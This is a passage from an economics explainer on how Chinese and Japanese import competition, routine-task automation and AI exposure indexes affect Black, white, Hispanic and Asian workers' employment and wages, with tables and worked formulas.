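|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate in manufacturing | −8.5% | −5.8%* | −8.3% |
| Employment rate outside manufacturing | +0.5%* | +4.3% | −1.6%* |
| Overall employment rate | −1.0% | +2.0%* | −2.0% |
| Hourly wage | −0.6%* | +1.3%* | +0.8%* |

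\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Unlike in the 1970s and 1980s, when Japanese imports pushed Black men out of factories and had no such effect on white men, the data show no clear difference in how the two groups fared within manufacturing after 2000. But in zones exposed to Chinese competition, the share of Black adults working outside manufacturing grew, while the white share barely changed.

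Multiplying these effects by average exposure gives the total effect on each group. The average white person lived in a zone with 1.02 points of exposure, so the white employment rate fell by about 1.0%. The average Black person lived in a zone with 0.94 points, so the Black employment rate rose by about 1.9%, a gain of 2.9% relative to white people. Kahn and colleagues describe this as narrowing the employment gap by about 3 percentage points. But their equation measures proportional changes, and between 60% and 70% of adults had jobs, so the gap narrowed by closer to 2 percentage points. In the introduction they equate the narrowing with roughly 15% of the gap, and in the conclusion with about 30% of the 2018 gap, so the share is uncertain.

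The gain of 1.9% is uncertain, because the estimated effect on overall Black employment could easily be zero. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Black workers gained relative to white workers in the same places, but not that they did better than Black workers elsewhere. In the later estimates from their published version, one point of exposure had lowered white employment by 1.3% by 2014–19 and raised Black employment by only 0.6%. Using the average exposures in that version, Black workers' gain relative to white workers shrinks to about 2%, and white losses account for some 70% of it.

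The narrowing is fairly robust to other methods, though its estimated size varies. When Kahn and colleagues compared Black and white workers only within the same zone and year, the relative gain per point of exposure fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. Another test, based on the removal of the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods, gave an estimate of 2.2%, too imprecise to rule out zero. Before 2000, the Black–white gap had not been changing differently in the zones later affected by Chinese competition.

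Differences in exposure contributed almost nothing to the narrowing. Because Black workers lived in less exposed places, they lost fewer factory jobs but also missed some of the growth in other work, and the two effects canceled out. A forecaster who ranked the groups by exposure in 2000 would have correctly predicted that Hispanic workers would lose most and Black workers least, but partly by luck, because the response to the shock mattered much more than exposure.

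### Why Black workers found other jobs

Age and schooling don't explain why Black workers gained relative to white workers. Chinese imports hurt young workers and those without a high school diploma most, and Black workers were younger and had less schooling than white workers, so they would have been expected to lose more. Yet the relative gain appears at every level of education and among both men and women. Because it appears among men too, adding women to the sample doesn't explain the contrast with the Japan study, which covered only men.

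The Black gains came in trade, transport and warehousing and in professional services, which had reason to grow. Imported goods require workers to unload, store and sell them, and manufacturers that stopped making things in America often expanded their design, marketing and research there. Pay seems to have benefited too. According to *To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream*, the relative earnings of workers outside manufacturing rose after trade with China opened up, mainly because competition among suppliers helped their employers. The gains were smaller for people who were new to their firm or had low earnings, so someone who had just left a factory would have gained less.

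Kahn and colleagues think Black workers took these jobs more readily because they had less to lose by leaving manufacturing. In 1980 employed Black people were slightly more likely than employed white people to work in factories, but by 2000 they were clearly less likely. Black factory workers were also more likely than white ones to belong to a union in the early 1980s, but that gap shrank over the following decades. By 2000 the pay of Black factory workers had fallen behind that of comparable white workers. In their view, the 1980s had already eliminated most of the rent, or pay above what they could get elsewhere, that Black workers earned in factories, while white workers still had theirs when competition from China grew.

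In Milwaukee, earlier job losses had already done a lot of damage. *The Impact of Trade on Black Workers* (Western, Zessoules and colleagues, 2021) reports that manufacturing employment in the city fell by 77% between 1963 and 2009. By 2010 only 45% of the city's Black men had a job, compared with 77% of its white men, a gap that a relative gain of 2 or 3% would do little to narrow.

Records of job changes in late 2000, before competition from China surged, fit the idea that Black workers were less tied to factory work. About 76% of Black factory workers who changed employers left manufacturing, compared with 68% of white and Hispanic ones. But Black workers also lived in places with fewer factories exposed to that competition, and perhaps with fewer factories to move to. Their looser ties also had a downside, as 3.9% of Black factory workers left employment altogether each quarter, compared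 with 2.7% of white ones.

The evidence on rents is circumstantial. The working paper compares Black and white workers' wages within manufacturing, and that gap could widen because employers everywhere paid Black workers less. The published version compares factory pay with other pay within each group, which is more relevant to the argument. Kahn and colleagues also allow that Black workers may have taken service jobs because they had less to fall back on. White workers may have had a better safety net, or may not have seen a warehouse job as a substitute for the one they had lost. These explanations are all consistent with the same employment figures, but they have very different implications for how well Black workers were doing.

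### Why Hispanic workers lost more

Hispanic workers in exposed zones lost about twice as much employment as white workers, and most of the difference arose outside manufacturing. Kahn and colleagues found that Hispanic employment in other sectors grew when imports competed with Hispanic workers' own industries, but shrank when imports competed with the industries of white workers in the same zone. This test is only suggestive because the two kinds of exposure usually go together. A plausible explanation is that a factory with mostly white staff may depend on Hispanic cleaners, drivers and canteen workers, who lose their jobs when it closes even though an exposure formula gives their own work a score of zero.

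Schooling explains much of the rest. Far more Hispanic than white workers had left high school without a diploma, and dropouts in every group lost the most. Kahn and colleagues roughly estimate that this difference in schooling could account for all of the extra Hispanic loss. The extra loss also disappears when they control for each group's education, age and type of work, while the relative gain for Black workers barely changes.

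The timing suggests a link to construction, where many Hispanic men worked. The extra loss was greatest in 2008–10, after the housing boom collapsed. Other research found that the collapse was worse in places more exposed to China. Laid-off factory workers buy fewer houses, so the import shock may have contributed to the collapse. Hispanic workers in these places therefore faced import competition and a housing slump at about the same time.

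According to the working paper, Hispanic workers had recovered their losses relative to white workers by 2018. The overall gap that existed before the shock remained. The published estimates suggest a less complete recovery. For 2014–19, Hispanic workers' extra loss in overall employment is too small to distinguish from zero, but one point of exposure still lowers Hispanic employment outside manufacturing by 2.3% relative to white employment, a result of borderline statistical significance. The Hispanic results are also less certain than the Black ones because the Hispanic–white gap had been changing differently in the exposed zones during the 1980s and 1990s.

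### Places recovered, but factory workers did not

Kahn and colleagues compare groups of people in the same place at different dates, so they can't tell whether a man who lost a factory job in 2003 was working in a warehouse in 2010. *Places versus People* tracks such moves by following individuals through payroll records in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. Few factory workers made that move. Most people who worked in factories exposed to Chinese competition in 2000 stayed in manufacturing until they retired, though their earnings grew more slowly, and some stopped working.

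Places exposed to Chinese competition did much better than the people who worked in their factories. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) finds that one standard deviation of exposure eliminated about one in seven factory jobs by 2019, but that growth in other work had offset the loss by 2013. The new jobs were in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants, and about two-thirds of the net growth in employment was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of earnings. Population grew faster than employment, so the share of adults with a job remained depressed in 2019.

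Most of the people who took these jobs were new to the local labor market, and many had been children in 2000. US-born Hispanic workers, immigrants, women and college graduates were overrepresented among them, while fewer young white people started work in these places than before. White men who already worked in the factories became less likely to move away, and they account for the entire fall in migration out of exposed areas. Autor and colleagues suggest family ties and the expense of moving as possible reasons. The men may also have stayed because the towns where they could have found similar work were in economic trouble too.

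These findings suggest that the Black gains more likely came from young adults who took first jobs outside factories, where they would once have started, than from laid-off factory workers who retrained for service jobs. More than half of the long-run fall in factory employment came from young people who never entered, and Black and white people without degrees were prominent among them. If the gains did come from young adults, middle-aged Black factory workers may have fared as badly as their white colleagues without this showing in the average for all Black adults.

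The findings on Hispanic workers also seem to conflict. They filled many of the new service jobs, yet Kahn and colleagues found that their employment rate outside manufacturing fell. The two studies measure employment differently. *Places versus People* divides the number of workers by the zone's population in 2000, so every newcomer with a job raises the figure. Kahn and colleagues divide it by the Hispanic population at the time. The first measure can rise while the second falls if the Hispanic population grows faster than the number of Hispanic workers.

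White workers' losses also had political effects. *Relative Exposure to Negative Economic Shocks, Racial Animus, and Voting* (Jones, Owen and Sung, 2026) found that anti-Black animus and the Republican share of the presidential vote increased where the shock hit white workers harder than Black workers.

### A study that found the opposite

Some researchers dispute that Black workers were relatively spared. A brief by Western and colleagues for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative presents research by William Spriggs, Nyanya Browne and Bethel Cole-Smith of Howard University. The research found that each percentage point of import exposure cut Black employment by 3.2 percentage points and Black earnings by 3.84, while overall wages did not change. On this evidence, Chinese competition widened racial inequality, and Black hiring in the affected industries had not recovered by 2019.

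The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. The Howard study measures inequality partly by the Black share of employment. That share falls when Hispanic workers and immigrants move in and find jobs, as they did in exposed places after 2010, even if no Black worker is worse off. But this can't explain the fall in Black earnings, or a drop in the Black employment rate if the 3.2 points refer to that rate.

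The brief is hard to assess because it describes its main result inconsistently. It gives 32.4 as a fall in percentage points in one place and as a percentage of jobs in another. It uses the figure in a third way to reach its total of 405,679 lost jobs, which is 32.4% of the 1.25 million jobs that Black workers lost in the exposed industries between 1991 and 2011. Kahn and colleagues define their measures clearly and test them in several ways, so their result deserves more weight. The studies find that Black workers lost factory jobs because of Chinese imports, but they differ on whether other work made up for the loss.

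### Who holds the well-paid jobs

Japanese and Chinese competition both removed factory jobs, but the group with the most to lose changed between the two. In 1970 the pay advantage of factory work over retail was larger for Black men than for white men, and Black men were still moving into factory work. By 2000 white workers had the larger advantage. Manufacturing still offered people without a degree their best chance of a good wage. Of its non-college workers, 40% were in the top third of all earners, compared with 23% of non-college workers elsewhere. Whether a shock widens or narrows racial gaps thus seems to depend heavily on which group holds the well-paid jobs it removes, and on what those workers could earn instead.

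From 2000 to 2014–19, the share of Black adults with a factory job fell by about a third, compared with just over a quarter for white adults. In the 1980s, a similar decline had coincided with a widening racial employment gap. This time, the overall Black employment rate rose by about 5% while the white rate fell by 2%.

Hispanic workers don't fit this rule well. They earned less in factories than comparable white workers, so they should have had less to lose, yet they lost more. A low factory wage evidently doesn't protect a group whose other main employers are builders and businesses that depend on the factory.

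The rule also applies to groups better than to individuals. Exposed towns lost well-paid jobs, but the best-paid workers in their factories were the most likely to recover. Employment fell sharply among the manufacturing workers who had earned least in 2000, while those in the top third of earners had almost caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

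## How does the sorting of workers into jobs make a new technology's effects racial?

How unequal the effects of a trade shock or a new technology can be depends partly on how differently racial groups are spread across occupations. The usual measure is the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to change occupation for two groups to be spread alike:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*a*(*o*) − *b*(*o*)|

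Here *a*(*o*) and *b*(*o*) are the shares of groups A and B that work in occupation *o*, and the vertical bars mean that minus signs are dropped. Take an invented economy with three occupations:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Factory work | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Construction | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so *D* is 20%. A fifth of Group B would have to move into offices, half of them from factories and half from construction. The formula halves the sum because each move reduces the differences in two types of job.

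The index does not show which group a technology will hurt more. If software eliminates one office job in ten, Group A loses 5% of its jobs and Group B loses 3%. If robots eliminate one factory job in ten, Group A loses 3% and Group B loses 4%.

But the part of a racial gap in job loss that comes from sorting can't exceed *D* multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest occupational loss rates. In the office example, this ceiling is 20% of 10 points, or 2 points, which is also the gap between the groups. When *D* is modest, sorting alone produces a large racial gap only if a technology eliminates a large share of the jobs in some occupations and few or none in others.

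### How far apart the groups are

The table below applies the formula to ten broad occupational groups, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 averages and October 2026 figures. It compares each group of workers with white workers of the same sex.

| | 2025 average | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 19% | 17% |
| Hispanic men | 19% | 18% |
| Asian men | 20% | 23% |
| Black women | 10% | 12% |
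| Hispanic women | 17% | 15% |
| Asian women | 11% | 12% |

The October figures come from a single month's survey, so small differences between the columns mean little. The Hispanic figures are probably too low because the white category includes many Hispanic people. In every group, men's jobs differ more from white workers' jobs than women's jobs do.

Broad job categories also hide some of the segregation. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* for the third quarter of 2026, the index is about 15% for both Black and Asian workers when jobs are grouped into ten categories and men and women are combined. With 22 categories, it rises to only 16% for Black workers but to 21% for Asian workers. The Asian figure rises more because programmers are no longer grouped with teachers and nurses. Using hundreds of detailed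 occupations would give even higher values.

Occupational gaps between Black and white graduates have narrowed more in some kinds of work than in others. *Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) reports that among employed men with a bachelor's degree, 2% of Black men and 12% of white men worked in sales in 1960. By 2018 the figure was about 10% for both. In engineering the 1960 shares were 3% and 14%, and white graduates are still twice as likely as Black graduates to be engineers.

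Changes over a single year are harder to interpret. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of employed white people in the official figures fell by 4.9 million, while the number of employed people outside the white, Black and Asian categories rose by 3.4 million. The bureau updates its population estimates every January, and most of this change probably comes from how it counts people rather than from lost jobs.

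### Production jobs and Japanese imports

Batistich and Bond's measure of exposure to Japanese imports did not account for workers' occupations within the factory. Enriquez (2024), working with the economist Fidan Ana Kurtulus, used records from individual workplaces to test whether occupation explained the unequal losses. Imports reduced the number of Black machine operators relative to white ones, and two-thirds of that relative decline occurred because Black workers' occupations were more exposed to imports. The remaining third must have other causes, which could include schooling, seniority or how employers chose whom to keep.

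The difference in occupational exposure was associated with local prejudice against Black people. Prejudice could have determined who got which job long before the imports arrived, even if it had little influence on whom factories dismissed afterwards. That would be consistent with Batistich and Bond's finding that Black factory workers fared no worse where the segregationist George Wallace had done well. A comparison of dismissals alone would then miss most of the effect of prejudice.

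The two studies differ on total manufacturing employment. Enriquez and Kurtulus found a substantial fall, whereas Batistich and Bond, in a draft paper, found no measurable change after controlling for the makeup of each zone. Both studies found that Black incomes fell.

### Routine work after 1980

Computers took over many routine tasks, the kind that follow set rules. Dicandia (2026), in *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps*, found that the share of Black men in routine occupations rose between 1980 and 2000, while the share of white men fell from 23% to 19%. Economists had expected workers of every race to leave these occupations.

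Dicandia used a common index of routine task intensity:

RTI = ln(*R*) − ln(*A*) − ln(*M*)

The scores come from a government dictionary of occupations published in 1977. *R* measures the need for finger dexterity and for keeping to set standards, *A* the need for quantitative reasoning and planning, and *M* the need to coordinate eye, hand and foot. Dicandia counted the top third of occupations as routine. The ten highest-scoring occupations include secretaries, bank tellers, bookkeepers, cashiers and postal clerks. Since most of the ten are not factory jobs, the rise among Black men is compatible with their loss of factory work in the same years.

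Men with no more than a high school diploma account for the divergence. Among men with some college education, both races left routine work, though not to the same extent. The increase among Black men was largest for those aged 20 to 30, so older workers staying in their jobs does not fully explain it.

Black men had already begun moving into routine jobs before 1980, and at first this was probably progress, because the jobs paid middling wages. But Black men kept moving into these jobs as they became less attractive.

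To see how this affected wages, Dicandia split the racial gap at each point of the wage distribution into a part due to differences in characteristics such as schooling and occupation, and a part due to differences in what employers paid for the same characteristics. Between 1980 and 2000, the part due to unequal pay for the same characteristics shrank across most of the distribution, but changes in the occupation component widened the gap. Clerical work was the only occupational group in which changes in who held the jobs widened the gap notably. Overall, the gap narrowed in the bottom half of the distribution, grew in the top half and barely changed at the median.

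In the third of commuting zones where routine jobs were most common in 1980, the racial gap narrowed only for the lowest-paid 40% of men, compared with the lowest-paid 60% elsewhere. This fits Dicandia's account, although the two sets of places may have differed in other ways.

Dicandia explains the divergence with a model in which employers can't observe ability directly and rely on an imperfect signal, such as an interview. They combine the signal with the average ability of all workers:

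expected ability = (1 − *w*) × average + *w* × signal

The weight *w* is smaller when the signal is less reliable, and the model assumes that employers read Black applicants less accurately. Suppose average ability is 100 and two applicants both give a signal of 120. If *w* is 0.5 for the white applicant and 0.25 for the Black applicant, the employer estimates their abilities at 110 and 105. If both signals were 80, the estimates would be 90 and 95. Employers' estimates for Black applicants are therefore closer to the average, and routine jobs are in the middle of the model's labor market.

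New technology then makes ability matter less in routine jobs. Typesetting, for example, required a skilled typographer until desktop publishing software let less skilled people do it. Some workers now move up into routine jobs, while others leave them for abstract work, which rewards ability more. Because employers judge Black and white workers differently, the balance between these two moves differs by race, and the share of Black workers in routine jobs can rise while the share of white workers falls.

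The model shows only that statistical discrimination could have produced the pattern. Its basic form also wrongly predicts that white workers are more likely than Black workers to hold manual jobs. Dicandia notes that allowing average ability to differ between the groups would fix this. Employers might have produced much the same movement without misreading any signals if they still refused to hire Black men for abstract jobs.

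### When the reward for a task rises

A technology can also widen a racial gap without eliminating any jobs, by changing what employers pay for different tasks. Hurst and colleagues built a model of this to explain why the wage gap between Black and white men stopped closing. Among men with the same education, Black men's wages were about 40 log points below white men's in 1960 and about 20 below in 1980, then stayed roughly there until 2018. (A gap of 40 log points means earning 67% as much, and a gap of 20 means 82%.)

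The model describes each occupation as a bundle of four kinds of task. Abstract, routine and manual tasks come from earlier research, and Hurst and colleagues added contact tasks, which involve dealing with colleagues or customers. A white man *i* in occupation *o* earns:

log wage = *A*(*t*) + *A*(*o*) + Σ *β*(*k*,*t*) × *τ*(*o*,*k*) × *φ*(*i*,*k*)

The first two terms set a base wage for the year and the occupation. For each task *k*, *β* is its price in year *t*, *τ* is how much of it the occupation requires, and *φ* is the man's skill at it. For a Black man, the equation becomes:

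log wage = *A*(*t*) + *A*(*o*) + *B*(*t*) + Σ *β*(*k*,*t*) × *τ*(*o*,*k*) × [*φ*(*i*,*k*) + *η*(*k*,*t*) + *δ*(*k*,*t*)]

*B* covers anything that affects Black men's pay in all occupations, such as civil rights law or the minimum wage. *η* is the average racial gap in skill at the task, which Hurst and colleagues attribute to past and present discrimination in schooling and training, not to innate differences. *δ* is discrimination in pay between equally skilled men. *γ* is a barrier that affects which job a man takes but not what he earns in it. It covers employers shutting Black men out of some kinds of work, or colleagues and customers making that work unpleasant.

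Because *β* multiplies *η* and *δ*, a higher price for a task increases the wages lost to any existing barrier. Suppose a job consists of one unit of abstract work, priced at 0.10, and that a white man and a Black man would each have a skill of 3 without barriers. If *η* and *δ* together equal −1, the white man earns 30 log points above the base wage and the Black man 20. If the barrier then shrinks to −0.8 while the price rises to 0.15, the white man earns 45 log points above the base wage and the Black man 33. The gap grows from 10 log points to 12 even though the barrier fell by a fifth. At the old price, the gap would have shrunk to 8.

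Higher pay for abstract work also widens the gap because Black men are less likely to do such work. The racial difference in sorting into abstract occupations hardly changed from 1960 to 2018, even after adjusting for schooling, while the difference in contact occupations narrowed considerably.

Hurst and colleagues estimated the task prices from white men's wages and job choices. They inferred the total barrier for each task from how differently Black and white men sorted into occupations, then used differences in pay to separate *η* and *δ* from *γ*. They had to correct the pay comparison for selection, because Black men who reach abstract jobs despite the barriers may be unusually skilled, which would make the barriers look too small.

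They estimate that from 1980 to 2018, falling barriers narrowed the wage gap by about 5.5 log points, while changes in task prices widened it by about 7.0. Between 1960 and 1980, the prices of different tasks had moved together, so they did not offset the gains from falling discrimination. The results also help explain why, after 1980, the gap kept narrowing in the South, where barriers still had far to fall, but widened in the rest of the country.

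For contact tasks, nearly all of the barrier (*γ*) was that Black men had trouble getting into these jobs or reason to avoid them. Once there, they earned about the same return as white men. For abstract tasks, about half of the barrier was a gap in skills. The racial gap in contact work, but not in abstract work, was larger in states where white residents expressed more prejudice in surveys. Hurst and colleagues also cite an experiment with fictitious job applications in which the racial gap in employers' replies was largest for jobs dealing with customers.

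How much of the racial wage gap the model attributes to skill differences and how much to discrimination depends on its assumptions, including the statistical distribution of skills. The finding about task prices is more robust. When abstract skills earn higher wages, the gap widens whether the barrier is poor schooling or unfair pay, and ordinary wage regressions that control for task prices gave an effect of about the same size.

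The same equation suggests that AI could narrow or widen the racial wage gap. If language models lowered the pay for abstract skills, the gap between Black and white men would tend to narrow, mainly because white men's pay would fall. If they made people with those skills more productive and raised their pay, the gap would tend to widen, as it did after 1980.

### Who holds which jobs now

The following shares of each group's employment are 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

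| | White men | Black men | Hispanic men | Asian men | White women | Black women | Hispanic women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and finance | 20.7% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 18.9% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 20.6% |
| Professional | 18.9% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 39.1% | 30.1% | 25.9% | 19.7% | 39.1% |
| Service | 12.4% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 10.1% | 19.3% | 26.8% | 29.7% | 17.6% |
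| Sales | 8.8% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Office support | 5.3% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 15.4% | 15.7% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| Construction and extraction | 10.6% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Production | 6.5% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Transport and moving goods | 9.8% | 18.4% | 13.3% | 7.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Office support, which includes customer service and postal work, is divided much more by sex than by race. Black, white and Hispanic women are almost equally likely to do it, and Asian women are considerably less likely. If software eliminated a tenth of these jobs evenly across groups, Black women would lose 1.6% of their employment and white women 1.5%. Black men would lose 0.8% and white men 0.5%. The broad category may hide larger racial differences, because call centers, post offices and law firms'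 secretarial staffs may differ in racial makeup.

Driverless vehicles and warehouse robots would have a more unequal effect. If a tenth of transport jobs disappeared, Black men would lose 1.8% of their employment and white men 1.0%. Robots that could build houses would hurt Hispanic men most. In 2025, the construction industry employed 13.4% of Hispanic workers and 3.8% of Black workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Manufacturing now employs a smaller share of Black workers (7.7%) than of white (9.7%) or Asian workers (10.0%), so another wave of factory closures would start from a very different racial distribution of jobs than existed in 1980.

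In the third quarter of 2026, 14.0% of Asian workers had computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 3.5% of white workers and 2.9% of Black workers. Asian workers held 26% of those jobs but only 8% of all jobs. Their concentration in this field accounts for much of their high scores on AI exposure indexes.

Black workers were the most likely to work in healthcare support, for instance as home health aides. The share was 6.9%, compared with 2.8% of white workers. They were also more likely to have government jobs, which include teaching and hospital work as well as public administration. Among employed people, 16.7% of Black people had a government job, compared with 13.1% of white people and 9.1% of Asian people, which is why the public-sector job losses of 2025 affect racial groups unequally.

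### Gateway jobs

Counting lost jobs may understate what a group loses, because some jobs matter mainly as a route to better ones. A gateway occupation is one that people without a college degree can enter and later leave for better-paid work, as when a customer service agent becomes an office manager. If AI eliminates the customer service job, the office manager job becomes harder to reach even if nobody automates it.

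Some researchers expect Black workers to suffer most from losses of this kind. Axios' *Researchers warn AI could add billions to U.S. racial wealth gap* (2023), which covered a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, listed faster job loss from automation among the risks to Black Americans. It also cited their lower pay and their more limited access to computers, broadband and digital skills.

The job shares only partly support this claim. Black men are more likely than white men to work in office support, but among women, who hold most of these jobs, race makes almost no difference. A stronger argument is that construction offers most Black workers little replacement for a lost office career, because it employs a much smaller share of Black men than of white men and hardly any women of either race. The jobs that Black people hold in large numbers, such as those in healthcare support and transport,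 are harder for a language model to take over, but they don't necessarily lead to better jobs.

A gateway job can also lose its value without disappearing. Black men with little schooling were still moving into routine jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, when those jobs offered less than they had a decade earlier. This would have appeared as a gain in an employment count. AI could have a similar effect if employers kept their entry-level office staff but gave software the more demanding tasks, from which beginners learn.

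Recent figures are consistent with a narrowing gateway. The share of Black workers employed in office support fell from 12.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 11.1% a year later, while the share of white workers stayed close to 10%. Over the same year, the share of Black workers in transport and goods-moving jobs rose from 11.1% to 13.2%. A single year's change may be partly noise, and these figures don't tie it to AI. They also don't show whether any clerks became drivers, or whether warehouse jobs offer as good a chance of promotion as office jobs did. Settling the gateway claim would require records that follow individual workers without degrees from their first jobs to their later ones, separately by race.

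## Which groups hold the jobs that AI can do?

Most indexes that compare racial groups find that Asian workers are the most likely to hold jobs that language models can do, followed by white, Black and Hispanic workers. Yet some advocacy groups and consultants warn that Black and Hispanic workers are most at risk, and Black workers are more worried than white workers. Both views can be right because they are mostly based on measurements of different things.

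### From tasks to a racial average

American indexes usually start from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, for example, worked with 18,796 pairs of tasks and occupations. People or, increasingly, language models then rate each task. On the scale that Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 if even that would not be enough. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

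*e*(*o*) = Σ *w*(*o*,*k*) × *r*(*o*,*k*)

Here *r* is the rating of task *k* and *w* is the share of working time that people in occupation *o* spend on that task. Some researchers weight tasks by importance instead of time.

A hypothetical legal assistant spends 35% of the day drafting letters, 40% searching the firm's case files and 25% accompanying clients to court. A chatbot can draft the letters by itself, could search the files if someone connected it to them, and can't go to court. The job's exposure score is therefore 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.55, which is narrowly above the 0.5 threshold researchers often use to call an occupation exposed.

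Researchers use race only at the last step, when they match each occupation's score to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The survey records each worker's race and occupation, so researchers can calculate a racial group's average score or the share of the group above a cutoff. Every legal assistant gets the same score regardless of race, so an index can show a racial gap only where the groups hold different occupations.

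### What the indexes have found

*Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (Kochhar, 2023) is an early version of this exercise, done for the Pew Research Center. Pew's researchers rated 41 broad activities rather than thousands of tasks. O\*NET lists these activities, such as getting information or handling and moving objects, for every occupation. The researchers used their own judgment to class 16 activities as highly exposed to AI, 16 as moderately exposed and nine as barely exposed.

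They then looked at how important each kind of activity is in each job, on O\*NET's scale from 1 to 5. For mechanical drafters, who draw working diagrams of machinery, the highly exposed activities have an average importance of 3.28 and the barely exposed ones 2.16. (The 2.16 comes from Kochhar's chart. The text gives 2.36, apparently by mistake.) For nannies, the averages are 2.36 and 3.03. Kochhar ranked occupations by the relative importance of highly exposed activities and called the top quarter, which includes drafters, "most exposed." The "least exposed" quarter, which includes nannies, came from a separate ranking by barely exposed activities.

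The table shows where people worked in 2022 and what they earned. Kochhar counted Hispanic people separately from the other groups.

| | In most exposed jobs | In least exposed jobs | Hourly pay, most exposed | Hourly pay, least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24% | 18% | $41 | $20 |
| White | 20% | 19% | $34 | $21 |
| Black | 15% | 27% | $28 | $19 |
| Hispanic | 13% | 34% | $29 | $19 |

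Pay hardly differed by race in the jobs least exposed to AI, but in the most exposed jobs Asian workers earned nearly 50% more than Black workers. One reason is that the most exposed category includes very different jobs. Asian workers made up 8% of all workers in that category but about a third of its computer hardware engineers.

These ratings were forecasts of what AI would be good at, made within months of ChatGPT's release. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) redid the analysis with records of what people used AI for. Anthropic had matched conversations on its Claude.ai site to O\*NET tasks, and Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns weighted each task by how often workers perform it. Some of Pew's ratings did not match this usage. Pew had rated operating vehicles and equipment as highly exposed, but no Claude conversations matched that activity. Thinking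 creatively, also rated highly exposed, accounted for 15% of conversations.

White and especially Asian workers were still more exposed than Black and Hispanic workers, and the gap between Asian workers and the average was larger than Pew had found. A likely reason is that people use Claude heavily for programming, where Asian workers are concentrated. Exposure also rose with education within each of the four groups, which suggests that much of the difference between them reflects who has a degree and the jobs that degrees lead to.

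The method, however, measures an occupation's share of all Claude conversations, not the share of the occupation's work that Claude can do. College teachers score 20%, the highest figure by far, partly because the household survey combines 37 kinds of college teacher into one occupation. Computer science teachers alone account for about 0.3% of conversations, and English teachers for about 1.2%. A big or broadly defined occupation can therefore look more exposed than a small one whose work is just as easy for AI.

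*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from Anthropic, avoids this problem by estimating how much of each job AI is covering. Its measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if it was feasible according to the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in records of Claude's use at work. The task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude only helps. Suppose Claude often helps people draft letters but nobody has connected it to case files. The legal assistant's observed exposure is then 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5%, compared with a theoretical score of 55%. If firms had Claude write the letters on its own, observed exposure would be 35%.

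Real occupations show similar differences. On the 2023 ratings, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programming was the most exposed occupation, with 75% coverage, followed by customer service. Data entry had 67% coverage. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no measurable coverage.

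Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. White people made up 65.1% of the most exposed group and 54.5% of the unexposed group, and Asian people were almost twice as common in the most exposed group, so Black and Hispanic workers together were less common in that group.

These percentages describe the makeup of each group, whereas Pew's describe each race's chance of being in it. The sizes of both groups are known, so these percentages can be roughly converted into chances like Pew's. White workers were about equally likely to be in the most exposed quarter and to have no coverage. Workers of all other races combined were about 1.6 times as likely to have no coverage as to be in the most exposed quarter, even though they include Asian workers.

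The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it may look, because they share data. All three rely on O\*NET and the same household survey, two use Claude's records, and Massenkoff and McCrory's measure also depends on the 2023 ratings. But other methods give similar results. Indeed Hiring Lab (2023), the research arm of the job site, also ranked Asian American and Pacific Islander workers highest and Hispanic workers lowest. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared a range of indexes and found that they converge on high-wage jobs, where white and Asian workers are overrepresented.

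### Robots, clerks and low pay

None of this applies to machines that do physical work. Kochhar deliberately left out robots, noting that industrial robots mostly threaten jobs held by low-wage workers, people without a high school diploma and younger men. Lower-skilled work was generally more exposed to earlier waves of automation, but *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) found that higher-skilled work in Britain is generally more exposed to generative AI.

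The table below shows how much the racial mix of the affected jobs depends on the technology. It combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job shares for 2025, in which the white, Black and Asian categories include Hispanic people. The last column gives office support jobs as a share of office support, management and professional jobs combined, which are roughly the jobs that language models could affect most.

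| | Management and professional | Production, transport and construction | Office support | Office support as a share of desk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 59.4% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 8% |
| White men | 39.6% | 26.9% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Black men | 28.4% | 31.7% | 7.7% | 21% |
| Hispanic men | 22.6% | 39.3% | 5.7% | 20% |
| Asian women | 59.7% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 14% |
| White women | 49.0% | 6.5% | 15.4% | 24% |
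| Black women | 40.9% | 8.2% | 15.7% | 28% |
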